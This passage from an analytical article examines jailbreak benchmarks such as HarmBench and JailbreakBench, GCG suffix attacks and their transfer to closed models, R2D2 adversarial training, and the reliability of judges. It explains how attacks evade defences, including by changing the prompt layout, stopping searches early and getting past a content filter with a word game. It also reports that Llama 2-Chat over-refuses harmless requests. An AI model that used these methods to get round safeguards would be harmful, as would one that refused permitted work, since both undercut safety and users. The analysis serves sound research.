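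The evidence that size doesn't matter is weaker. Four of the families in the table have only a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model, a narrow range. Qwen has a 72-billion-parameter version, but HarmBench has no GCG result for it. Only Llama 2-Chat has GCG results across a tenfold range of sizes. However, Meta trained its smaller models on answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model, so they would probably have behaved alike whatever the effect of size.

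One result in the main table is consistent with the models having learned from each other. The suffixes in the last GCG row were found by searching on the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models and two Vicuna models together. They worked on 22.1 per cent of requests to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which was not used in the search. Universal suffixes found on that model itself worked on only 10.8 per cent.

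The TAP prompts written against GPT-4 succeeded on 42 per cent of the contextual behaviours with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 21 and 15 per cent with the two smaller models. With 100 requests in the group, that gap is too large to put down to chance. Size may therefore matter for particular kinds of request even if it has little effect on the average.

### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

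HarmBench also includes a model that Mazeika and colleagues made to show what a strong attack could contribute to safety training. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to withstand the attacks.

GCG is slow, which makes it hard to train a model against it. One search took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model with a high-end graphics processor, and a model that changes during training constantly needs new attacks. Jain and colleagues had trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, without success. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and continues to improve them throughout training. In each round, it picks eight prompts, runs five steps of GCG on them against the current model and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep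 the attacks varied.

The update combines three losses. Let $x$ be a request with its suffix, $t$ the agreeable opening that GCG is trying to produce and $s$ a fixed refusal. The first two losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(s\mid x)$$

The away loss penalizes the model for giving a high probability to the agreeable opening, which is the probability GCG tries to raise. If a suffix has raised that probability to 0.90, the loss is 2.30, and if the probability is only 0.01, the loss is about 0.01. Training therefore acts strongly on openings that the attack has made likely and has little effect on the rest. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely instead. The third loss comes from ordinary training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

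Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 rounds, which took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running eight full GCG searches in every round would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it comes from the same base model. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
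|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| GCG, universal suffix from four models | 61.1 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Few-shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| Mean of all 16 rows | 62.3 | 18.9 | 8.4 |

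R2D2 resisted GCG far better than Llama 2-Chat did. GCG failed on all 200 standard behaviours, and nearly all its successes were on contextual ones. But TAP, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, succeeded on R2D2 almost as often as on Zephyr. Under the best available attack, R2D2's attack success rate is 60.8 per cent, closer to Vicuna's than to Llama 2-Chat's. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training against several different attacks may be necessary for wider protection.

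In the table, R2D2 complied with 14.2 per cent of plain requests but with only 5.5 per cent when GCG had added a suffix. On contextual behaviours, the rates were 48 and 21 per cent. R2D2 had seen harmful requests with strange suffixes throughout its adversarial training, so it may have learned to refuse partly because of the suffix itself. If so, its near-immunity to GCG is weaker evidence than it seems that it recognises harmful requests.

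Mazeika and colleagues write that R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models, behind the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat. But in their tables, the 70-billion-parameter version also has a lower average than R2D2, at 10.4 against 18.9. The discrepancy remains on the 320 text behaviours reserved for final testing, where the averages are 10.6 and 19.1.

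The other mismatches between the text and the tables are trivial. The text gives GCG's success rate on R2D2 as 5.9 per cent, while the tables give 5.5 for all behaviours and 6.3 for the test set. The text also puts R2D2's average rate over the three GCG variants at a quarter of Llama 2 13B Chat's, but the tables imply a fifth or less.

### Why HarmBench's GCG rates are lower than the original ones

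Zou and colleagues reported 56 per cent success on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they introduced GCG, using a separate suffix for each AdvBench behaviour. The closest HarmBench figure is 34.5 per cent on standard behaviours, since the overall figure of 32.5 per cent includes contextual and copyright requests. One test used 100 requests and the other 200, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two papers' other results also differ.

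| Success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B Chat, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B Chat, HarmBench standard | Vicuna 7B, AdvBench | Vicuna 7B, HarmBench standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 56 | 34.5 | 99 | 90.0 |
| GCG, universal suffix | 84 | 20.0 | 98 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt, one suffix per request | 45 | 17.0 | 95 | 75.5 |

The universal suffix on Llama 2-Chat shows by far the largest drop. In HarmBench it did worse than separate suffixes, as one would expect. The similarity of AdvBench's requests may explain much of its strong performance in 2023. After removing near-duplicates, Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, so many of the held-out requests were probably similar to ones the suffix already worked on. HarmBench's requests are more varied. This difference can't fully explain the drop, because the universal suffix still worked on 85.2 per cent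 of standard behaviours with Vicuna, but a model that is easy to jailbreak may not need a suffix that fits the request closely.

The judges also differed. Mazeika and colleagues list AdvBench's measure as a search for set phrases, so some of the answers counted in the 56 per cent may have neither refused nor helped.

The system prompt is another possible cause. Meta released Llama 2-Chat with a default system prompt that told it to be careful, then recommended omitting the prompt because the model was refusing too many harmless requests. Zou and colleagues illustrate their attack with a one-line instruction to be helpful and not harmful, but Llama 2-Chat may not have received that prompt in their experiments. HarmBench's description of Llama 2-Chat mentions no system prompt. If HarmBench used none, the model should have been easier to attack, so the difference in prompts could not explain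 HarmBench's lower rate. Measuring the prompt's effect would require running both tests with the same prompt.

### The cost of overcaution

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark also deliberately excludes ambiguous requests, which makes this problem worse because a model isn't penalised for refusing anything that sounds slightly dangerous.

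Llama 2-Chat is at the top of the HarmBench ranking, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it also refused a fifth of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It is unclear how much of its resistance to attacks comes from this general caution. Caution would explain why human-written jailbreaks fail, since many of them sound suspicious, but if caution were the only cause, GCG should not succeed on a third of requests.

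Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench to check whether R2D2 was still useful. It scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model and 7.3 for Zephyr, though Zephyr had an extra stage of training that R2D2 lacked. They describe this as preserving general performance, which is a little generous. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so it would not show whether R2D2 had begun to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

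### Llama 2-Chat as a baseline since 2025

Researchers still test new attacks on Llama 2-Chat more than three years after its release. *SlotGCG*, for example, tests it alongside newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Because the model's published weights don't change, a new attack can in principle be compared with every earlier one. HarmBench also remains in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) names it as one of five benchmarks used for red-teaming in the literature.

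The comparisons are inconsistent. *Sockpuppetting* collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests and finds 88, 68, 43, 33 and 23.7 per cent, the last from a 2025 paper. It suggests that randomness in the search is the likely reason. Randomness may explain some of the variation, but the figures do not all measure the same thing. The 88 per cent, which it credits to Zou and colleagues, matches their result for one universal suffix on the 25 requests used to find it, not their rate when each request has its own suffix.

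Papers also still judge attacks differently. *SlotGCG* has GPT-4 check answers during the search and stops as soon as one is harmful, so the attack gets many chances at each request. Judging only the final suffix would probably give a lower success rate.

Automated judges, including HarmBench's, still disagree about how often attacks succeed. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight of them with human labels on answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. According to the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent of those to Llama-3, a negligible difference. HarmBench's judge put the rates at 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, which makes Llama-2 look weaker. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, which makes Llama-3 look weaker.

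HarmBench's judge missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successful answers, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. If it made similar mistakes on Llama 2-Chat in 2024, the benchmark would have undercounted successes in the category where that model was already weakest. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that people did not count as harmful, most of them refusals of requests about weapons.

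With all eight judges, removing the refusal direction from a model's activations beat GCG by a much larger margin, 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the model and the judge. Anyone with the weights can carry out this attack. HarmBench's 2024 comparison did not include it because the methods it tested change the prompt, not the model.

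## Why a later test reported 100 per cent success

GCG, the most effective HarmBench attack on Llama 2-Chat, succeeded on about a third of the requests. Two months later, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that their attack succeeded on every request they tried, with all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and with R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG. They adapted the attack to each model and guided it with the model's next-token probabilities instead of gradients.

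Llama 2-Chat's weights had not changed in those two months, so the gap must come from differences between the tests. The attack, the number of tries, the requests and the judge all differed.

### Adapting the attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues call an attack adaptive if its designer aimed it at a particular defence. They tailored their attack to each model but not to each request. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, their first version worked on none of the 50 requests, an intermediate version on half of them and the final version on all of them.

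The final version had a success rate of only 12 per cent on R2D2. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts with a particular layout, a request followed by a suffix, so they changed the layout. That alone raised the success rate to 90 per cent, and adding a search raised it to 100. The new layout was less effective on Llama 2-Chat. These results support the suspicion that R2D2 had partly learned to recognise GCG's suffixes. They also show that one attack's failure on a model may be little evidence that the model would resist a different attack.

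Adapting the attack seems to account for most of the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues list an earlier GCG result of 54 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 50 requests, so the other 46 points come mainly from the change of attack. HarmBench reported 34.5 per cent for GCG on its standard behaviours. Differences in the requests, the judge and how each team ran GCG might explain the further gap of about 20 points. This split is rough because it combines results from several teams.

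Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the Llama models Meta's default safety prompt, which they say makes jailbreaks harder, so the system prompt can't explain the higher rate.

### How much repetition explains

As with repeated sampling, repetition alone could take an attack from HarmBench's level to near-certain success. With ten independent tries that each succeed 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is

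$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

Real tries are not independent, because they share a request, a model and usually a method. A request that is hard for one try is likely to be hard for the next. For example, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, PAP, the attack that rewords requests persuasively, succeeded on 46 per cent of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with one try and 92 per cent with ten. Ten independent tries, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, would have succeeded on 99.8 per cent of requests. On 50 requests, that would usually mean no failures, but the reported rate implies four.

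HarmBench reported a success rate of only 2.7 per cent for PAP on the same model. Mazeika and colleagues had to use a different version of PAP because its original fine-tuned rewriting model was not public. They also averaged success over all of an attack's test inputs rather than counting the best of several tries.

Repetition explains less of the 100 per cent result. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten restarts, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat one was enough. The attack also did not need more computation for each request. In a later test in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), it queried Llama 2-Chat an average of 25 times per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG. The figure of 25 excludes preparation, including the queries used to find a good starting point. That preparation can be reused for many requests, but leaving it out understates the work needed to develop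 the attack.

### Fifty requests, then a hundred

The 50 requests came from AdvBench and were selected for the PAIR paper to be distinct from one another, which removes the near-duplicates that inflate results on the full set. They included none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours and none of its copyright behaviours, which lower every attack's success rate.

An attack can also succeed on all 50 requests in a test and fail on others. One that works on 94 per cent of similar requests would have nearly a one in 20 chance of succeeding on 50 in a row.

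JailbreakBench tests the adaptive attack on a more varied set of requests, with 100 behaviours in ten categories. Chao and colleagues made sure that each behaviour was unique and that a text model could carry it out, whereas AdvBench includes a request for a music video. The attack succeeded on 90 per cent of the JailbreakBench requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the earlier result largely held up. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because all three of the attack's inventors also worked on JailbreakBench.

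GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was only 3 per cent, down from 54 per cent in earlier results. Chao and colleagues describe GCG's results as slightly lower than earlier ones, which understates this fall, and attribute the lower rates to harder requests and a stricter judge. It seems doubtful that those two causes explain the whole fall, since the adaptive attack lost only ten points.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives a lower bound

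A benchmark can only try the attacks it contains. Let $S_a$ be the set of requests on which attack $a$ succeeds, out of $N$ requests in total. If $B$ is the benchmark's set of attacks and $A$ is the set of all possible attacks, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\max_{a\in B}|S_a| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\Big|\bigcup_{a\in B}S_a\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\Big|\bigcup_{a\in A}S_a\Big|$$

The first quantity is the success rate of the benchmark's best attack. The second is the share of requests that at least one of its attacks breaks. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 of 100 requests, an attacker who tries both will break 60. The third is the model's real vulnerability, which nobody can measure directly because $A$ includes attacks that nobody has thought of. Lin and colleagues point out the same asymmetry in their own search, where finding a harmful answer proves that one exists but failing to find one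 doesn't rule it out.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where defences repeatedly did well against standard attacks and then failed against attacks designed for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed that some defences had made the gradients useless to existing attacks without making the classifier much safer.

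Mazeika and colleagues cite that paper and call adaptive attacks vital for testing filters and other protections added around a model. But they think the robustness of the model itself is easier to establish with a "pre-existing battery of attacks". Andriushchenko and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a large set of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. The results for R2D2 support their argument. Its protection came entirely from training, and the highest success rate of any HarmBench attack against it was 60.8 per cent.

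JailbreakBench's own tests of defences have the same limitation. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that the adaptive attack had found for the undefended Llama 2-Chat and used them unchanged against three defences. The success rate was 73 per cent with a perplexity filter and 25 per cent with Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. It was zero with SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this is possibly the simplest kind of test and that attacks designed for these defences might do better.

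### Phrase lists, classifiers and general models as judges

The lower bound holds only if the judge is right when it reports a success. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels. Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases matched the human labels 56 per cent of the time. HarmBench's trained classifier matched them 78 per cent of the time, and two classifiers from Meta's Llama Guard series 72 and 88 per cent. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, general-purpose models instructed to act as judges, both exceeded 90 per cent. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B because its weights are public, which is much the same reason that HarmBench avoided GPT-4.

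In HarmBench's own tests, its classifier had agreed with people 93 per cent of the time. It did worse here partly because the test included 100 harmless examples, many of which it wrongly marked as jailbreaks. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so this mistake should have had little effect on its ranking.

The choice of judge does not explain the 100 per cent result either. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a success only when GPT-4 rated an answer 10 out of 10, and they checked the answers by hand. When they rescored the successful attacks on the three Llama 2-Chat models with other judges, Llama 3 70B also gave 100 per cent for each model, the phrase list gave 90 to 98 per cent, and Llama Guard 2 gave 88 to 92 per cent. Even the lowest figure is far above GCG's rate on HarmBench.

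The phrase list gave lower success rates than GPT-4 here, probably because some of the harmful answers contained a refusal phrase. Such lists often overcount successes instead.

A judge's mistakes add up when an attack is repeated. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of refusals as successes. If an attacker makes ten independent tries per request and keeps any success, the judge will report a jailbreak for about 40 per cent of requests that the model refused every time. Something similar may have happened with Claude 2.1, a closed model from Anthropic. The reported success rate of one attack on it rose from 14 per cent with one try to 64 per cent with ten and 100 per cent with a hundred. But GPT-4, the judge, had given top marks to some answers that agreed to help and then left every step blank. Andriushchenko and colleagues flag the result as unreliable and saw many such errors only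 on this model.

JailbreakBench forbids attackers from using its judge while they develop an attack, so that the judge is harder to exploit. HarmBench similarly provides a separate classifier for development.

### Answers that comply but are useless

A model can try to comply and still give a useless answer. Suppose a cookery model that should refuse to give soup recipes is tricked into writing one, but the recipe says to boil the leeks in vinegar for nine hours. The model has failed to refuse, but the user still can't make soup from the recipe.

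Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, call such answers hallucinations and argue that existing judges mistake many of them for real threats. Their examples include answers that argue against the request, drift to another topic, give false information or make no sense. They suspect that GCG's garbled suffixes can make answers less coherent.

Mei and colleagues built a stricter judge, BABYBLUE, which first applies HarmBench's classifier. Depending on the request, it then checks whether a flagged answer is coherent and uses the material supplied, whether its facts match an expert's reference answer, and whether any code runs. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of universal GCG suffixes under this judge on 100 requests that the team wrote or adapted.

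| Model | Refusal phrases | HarmBench's classifier | BABYBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51 | 28 | 9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 44 | 27 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 77 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 70 | 57 | 31 |

BABYBLUE could only lower the success rate, because it counts an answer as harmful only if HarmBench's classifier has already flagged it. To check whether the lower rate was justified, Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 answers. HarmBench's classifier had flagged 110 as harmful, and the experts disagreed on 40 of those. BABYBLUE had flagged 79, and the experts disagreed on 11. BABYBLUE missed 22 answers that the experts considered harmful, compared with 20 for HarmBench's classifier.

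The results differ partly because the tests define success differently. HarmBench accepts clear but faulty attempts, so the vinegar soup counts as a success. BABYBLUE comes closer to measuring how much harm an answer could do, which also depends on the model's competence. Llama 2-Chat's low score on it may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model with equally weak refusals could give more dangerous answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes a similar judge, which scores how much useful information an answer contains.

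Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that a perfect score from GPT-4 does not guarantee that an answer would help an attacker. Their 100 per cent success rate is good evidence that Llama 2-Chat's refusals can fail on a wide range of requests, but weaker evidence of how much harm the answers could do. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers had still not agreed by 2026 on how to judge jailbreaks.

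### What a rank can tell

JailbreakBench's results show how much a ranking can depend on a single attack. These are the success rates, in per cent, for Llama 2-Chat and the larger Vicuna model.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| A popular human-written jailbreak | 0 | 90 |
| PAIR | 0 | 69 |
| GCG | 3 | 80 |
| Adaptive attack | 90 | 89 |

With only the first three attacks, Llama 2-Chat would look almost unbreakable and Vicuna wide open. The fourth leaves nothing to choose between them.

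The ranking still has some value, because many people who try to jailbreak a model will copy a published prompt or run an existing program, and Llama 2-Chat withstands those attacks much better than Vicuna does. Its lead also mostly holds when the judge changes. In Mei and colleagues' table of results, Llama 2-Chat is less vulnerable than Vicuna under all three judges, even though the rates differ several-fold between judges. But a high rank does not mean that a model will resist someone who studies it and designs an attack for it.

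Llama 2-Chat's resistance also came with more refusals of harmless requests, which the ranking does not measure. When Chao and colleagues gave the two models 100 harmless requests, Vicuna refused 9 per cent and Llama 2-Chat more than 60 per cent.

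## The 2023 transfer test on closed models

GCG needs gradients, so it cannot search on a closed model. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a transfer attack, in which they found suffixes on open models and added them unchanged to requests for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and PaLM-2, the model behind Google's Bard chatbot. When they tried up to four suffixes on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6 per cent of the requests and Claude 2 with 2.1 per cent.

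### Where the suffixes came from

Llama 2-Chat was not the source of these suffixes, though accounts of the work can suggest otherwise. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team attacked "Meta's open-source chatbot" and then decided to try ChatGPT. In a talk later that year, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter (2023), who co-invented GCG, first names the open model as "Vicuna or Llama 2" but later says that they attacked mostly Vicuna.

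Zou and colleagues used Vicuna to search for two of the suffixes, and used both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, to search for a third. Both model families were built from Meta's first Llama models, which may be how Meta's name became attached to the attack.

Llama 2-Chat was also a target in the white-box experiments and one of the open models on which Zou and colleagues tried the Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes. They report nearly 100 per cent success on several open models that they had not used in the search, but they give Llama 2-Chat's result only as a bar in a chart. The bars are hard to interpret because the text describes them as the best of three suffixes and the caption describes them as an average.

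Some evidence suggests that attacks developed on other models transferred poorly to Llama 2-Chat. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which introduced the defence of that name, reports that GCG attacks did not transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2 in either direction.

### How the test worked

To find a suffix that works on several models, GCG adds up the losses across models as well as requests. If $s$ is the suffix, $x_j$ is one of the 25 training requests and $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the loss on model $m$, the search reduces

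$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(s)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\mathcal{L}_m(x_j,s)$$

Zou and colleagues produced the first two suffixes by running the search twice, with different random seeds, on the versions of Vicuna with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so $M$ was 2. For the third suffix they added Guanaco in the same two sizes, so $M$ was 4, although the paper's introduction mentions only the smaller Guanaco. Each search ran for 500 steps, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss.

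The source models had to share a token vocabulary because GCG adds their gradients entry by entry, and each entry must refer to the same token in every model. The closed models did not need that vocabulary because they received the finished suffix as text and tokenized it themselves.

Zou and colleagues then tested the three suffixes on 388 AdvBench behaviours, along with a fourth made by joining them together. They set the temperature and top-p to 0 for the OpenAI and Claude models, so that each prompt had one fixed answer. For PaLM-2 they kept the default settings, a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95, because harmful answers were more common with them. They drew eight answers to each PaLM-2 prompt and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

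### Results for each attack

The table gives the success rates in per cent. "Claude 1" was Claude Instant 1.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
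| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble (any of the four works) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The first two rows are baselines. GPT-4 complied with 8 per cent of the requests when asked directly, more than any other model, so not all of its later compliance is due to the suffixes. A plain instruction to begin by agreeing had a small effect on the OpenAI models and none on the others. GCG's suffixes produced much more compliance, even though the search for them was optimized to produce a similar opening.

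One Vicuna suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, but had almost no effect on either Claude model. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success because Zou and colleagues tried two such suffixes and reported the better result.

The suffix from four source models did better on GPT-3.5 and far better on Claude 1, where the success rate rose from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent, but slightly worse on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues ran the four-model search only once, and a second run might have produced a suffix that failed on Claude 1. The effect of adding source models, including Guanaco, is therefore uncertain.

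Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues observed that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and replied with a request for clarification. The joined suffix also did badly on PaLM-2, and they do not explain that drop.

### What the ensemble figure counts

Zou and colleagues' ensemble attack tried the four suffixes one after another and stopped at the first success. Its success rate on GPT-4 was 46.9 per cent, although no single suffix exceeded 34.5 per cent.

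Three of the success rates on GPT-4 were 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 per cent. If those successes had been independent, at least one of the three suffixes would have worked on

$$1-(0.655\times0.709\times0.758)\approx 65\%$$

of the requests. The actual figure with four suffixes was much lower, so the suffixes must often have worked on the same requests. GPT-4 seems to have been vulnerable on some requests and resistant on others, whichever suffix came with them.

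PaLM-2 gave eight answers to each of four prompts, so each request had up to 32 chances to succeed. The best single suffix had a success rate of 36.1 per cent over eight answers. If every request carried the same risk and the answers were independent, that would correspond to 5.4 per cent per answer. The true rate per answer must lie between 5.4 and 36.1 per cent, depending on how unevenly the risk was spread. A user who pasted in the suffix once would have seen this per-answer rate. PaLM-2's 66.0 per cent is therefore not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9.

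Four queries take an attacker almost no effort, so the ensemble rate is a reasonable estimate of what a determined user could have achieved with these suffixes, but a poor estimate of how reliably any one string transfers. Summaries of the results can easily omit this distinction. For example, the chart of closed models in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, another of GCG's inventors, shows only the ensemble results and the rates with no attack.

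The paper also gives conflicting versions of its headline success rates. Its overview reports 87.9 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent on GPT-4, while the table reports 86.6 and 46.9, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models together. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 are consistent throughout. The four overview and table percentages for the OpenAI models each match a whole number of requests out of 388, so the overview may come from another run or an earlier count of the same one. For GPT-4 the difference is 26 requests, which moves the success rate from over half to under half. The table is the safer source because it shows how each attack contributed.

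Zou and colleagues also reworded by hand the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused. One of them spent up to 30 seconds on each request, which brought the success rate close to 100 per cent. They did not repeat this systematically on other models. The result shows that the suffix had weakened GPT-3.5's refusals even where it had not overcome them, but because the rewording was manual, it does not test an automatic attack.

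### Searching for too long

A lower loss on the source models did not always mean better transfer. During the four-model search, Zou and colleagues tested intermediate suffixes on closed models. The transfer rate rose in the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply, but began to fall in the second half as the loss levelled off.

They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a search starts to fit peculiarities of the examples it was given. For example, an experimenter might search for a suffix that makes two open cookery models start their answers with "Leek". Early on, the search might add the word "vegetable", which would make "Leek" more likely in almost any cookery model. Later it might add a token that raises the probability of "Leek" only because of an accident in how those two models were trained. Both changes lower the loss, but the second does nothing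 for a third model and may even replace a word that was helping.

The published suffixes were therefore probably not the best the searches had found for transfer, because Zou and colleagues chose each one by its loss on the source models. An attacker could do better by stopping the search earlier, but would need a way to tell when to stop, such as testing each version on the closed model or on an open model left out of the search. The evidence is a curve from a single search, so it does not establish a general stopping point.

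Overfitting may also affect comparisons between attacks. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced the rewriting attack PAIR, reports that PAIR's prompts for Vicuna transferred better than GCG's suffixes to every model except GPT-3.5. The GCG suffixes in that test came from the final step of each search, when overfitting would be at its worst. Long searches are still common. *AnchorRep* (2026), for example, tests a defence with suffixes found on 20 source models, using 500 search steps for each prompt.

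### The filter in front of Claude

Claude 2 complied with only eight of the 388 requests under the ensemble. Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter may have lowered the rate for Claude. The chat interface appeared to check the user's text before the model saw it, and in many cases Claude produced no answer. In one example, the researchers got past this check by first playing a word game with Claude 2 that replaced key terms in the request.

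The filter probably does not explain the figures in the table. The researchers reported that it applied in the chat interface and not in the API, which developers call from their own programs. They set the temperature and top-p for the Claude models, which suggests that they used the API, and Wang's slides label the results as success rates "on API models". If they did use the API, the filter they noticed could not have blocked the suffixes.

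There may have been other filters, however. Mazeika and colleagues, who tested Claude for HarmBench some months later, write that Anthropic's API and Google's API for Gemini Pro included filters that they could not remove. They treat the results for both as measurements of a whole system, because outsiders could not tell whether the model or a filter had stopped an attack. For OpenAI's models, they believed they were seeing the model's own answers.

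An attacker using the hosted service does not need to know which part of it blocked a request. Knowing this matters more for judging whether Anthropic's safety training had made Claude 2 itself resistant to suffixes, which neither experiment determines.

### Later versions in HarmBench

HarmBench is the best check on the 2023 result, although it is not an exact repeat. Mazeika and colleagues did not test the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Zou and colleagues had attacked, because OpenAI had not promised to keep them available. They also used different suffixes, which they had found on the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models and Vicuna together, so in this experiment Llama 2-Chat was a source of suffixes for closed models.

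The table compares these suffixes with plain requests, in per cent. The standard behaviours are the ones most like AdvBench.

| Model | All 400 requests, plain | All 400 requests, with suffix | Standard requests, plain | Standard requests, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 16.5 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
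| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.3 | 22.3 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude 1 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

The suffixes more than doubled compliance on the November version of GPT-4 but added almost nothing on the June version. Both versions complied with about 22 per cent of requests with a suffix, but the June version complied with 21 per cent of the same requests without one.

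The suffix lowered compliance with some kinds of request, since a string of near-gibberish can distract a model from a task it would otherwise do. The June version of GPT-4 complied with 52 per cent of plain contextual requests and 47.5 per cent of those with a suffix. Gemini Pro reproduced copyrighted text for 22 per cent of plain requests but only 9 per cent of those with a suffix, which cancelled out the suffix's gains on other kinds of request.

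HarmBench averages over an attack's attempts instead of counting the best one, so the fairest comparison with the 2023 paper is between HarmBench's standard requests and the single-suffix rows of the earlier table. Transfer to GPT-3.5 was as strong as before, with success rates of 46 to 56 per cent in HarmBench and 34 to 47 per cent in the 2023 paper. Transfer to GPT-4 was weaker, at 14 to 21 per cent, down from 29 to 35, and the attacks still almost never worked on Claude 2. Much of the apparent drop on GPT-3.5, from 86.6 per cent to around 40, comes from comparing an ensemble on AdvBench with an average on a broader set of requests.

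The suffixes worked better on GPT-3.5, a closed model with weaker refusals, than on the two Llama 2-Chat models used to find them. On standard requests, they succeeded 16.8 and 13.0 per cent of the time on the Llama models, well below either GPT-3.5 result. White-box access to Llama 2-Chat did not guarantee that the search would defeat it.

Transferred suffixes had middling success rates on OpenAI's models compared with the other attacks in HarmBench. The TAP prompts written against GPT-4 did better, succeeding on 47.5 to 62.3 per cent of requests across the four OpenAI versions. On Claude 1, however, the suffixes had the highest success rate of any attack tested, at 12.1 per cent, while the TAP prompts succeeded on only 1.5 per cent of requests.

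### Disclosure and the companies' responses

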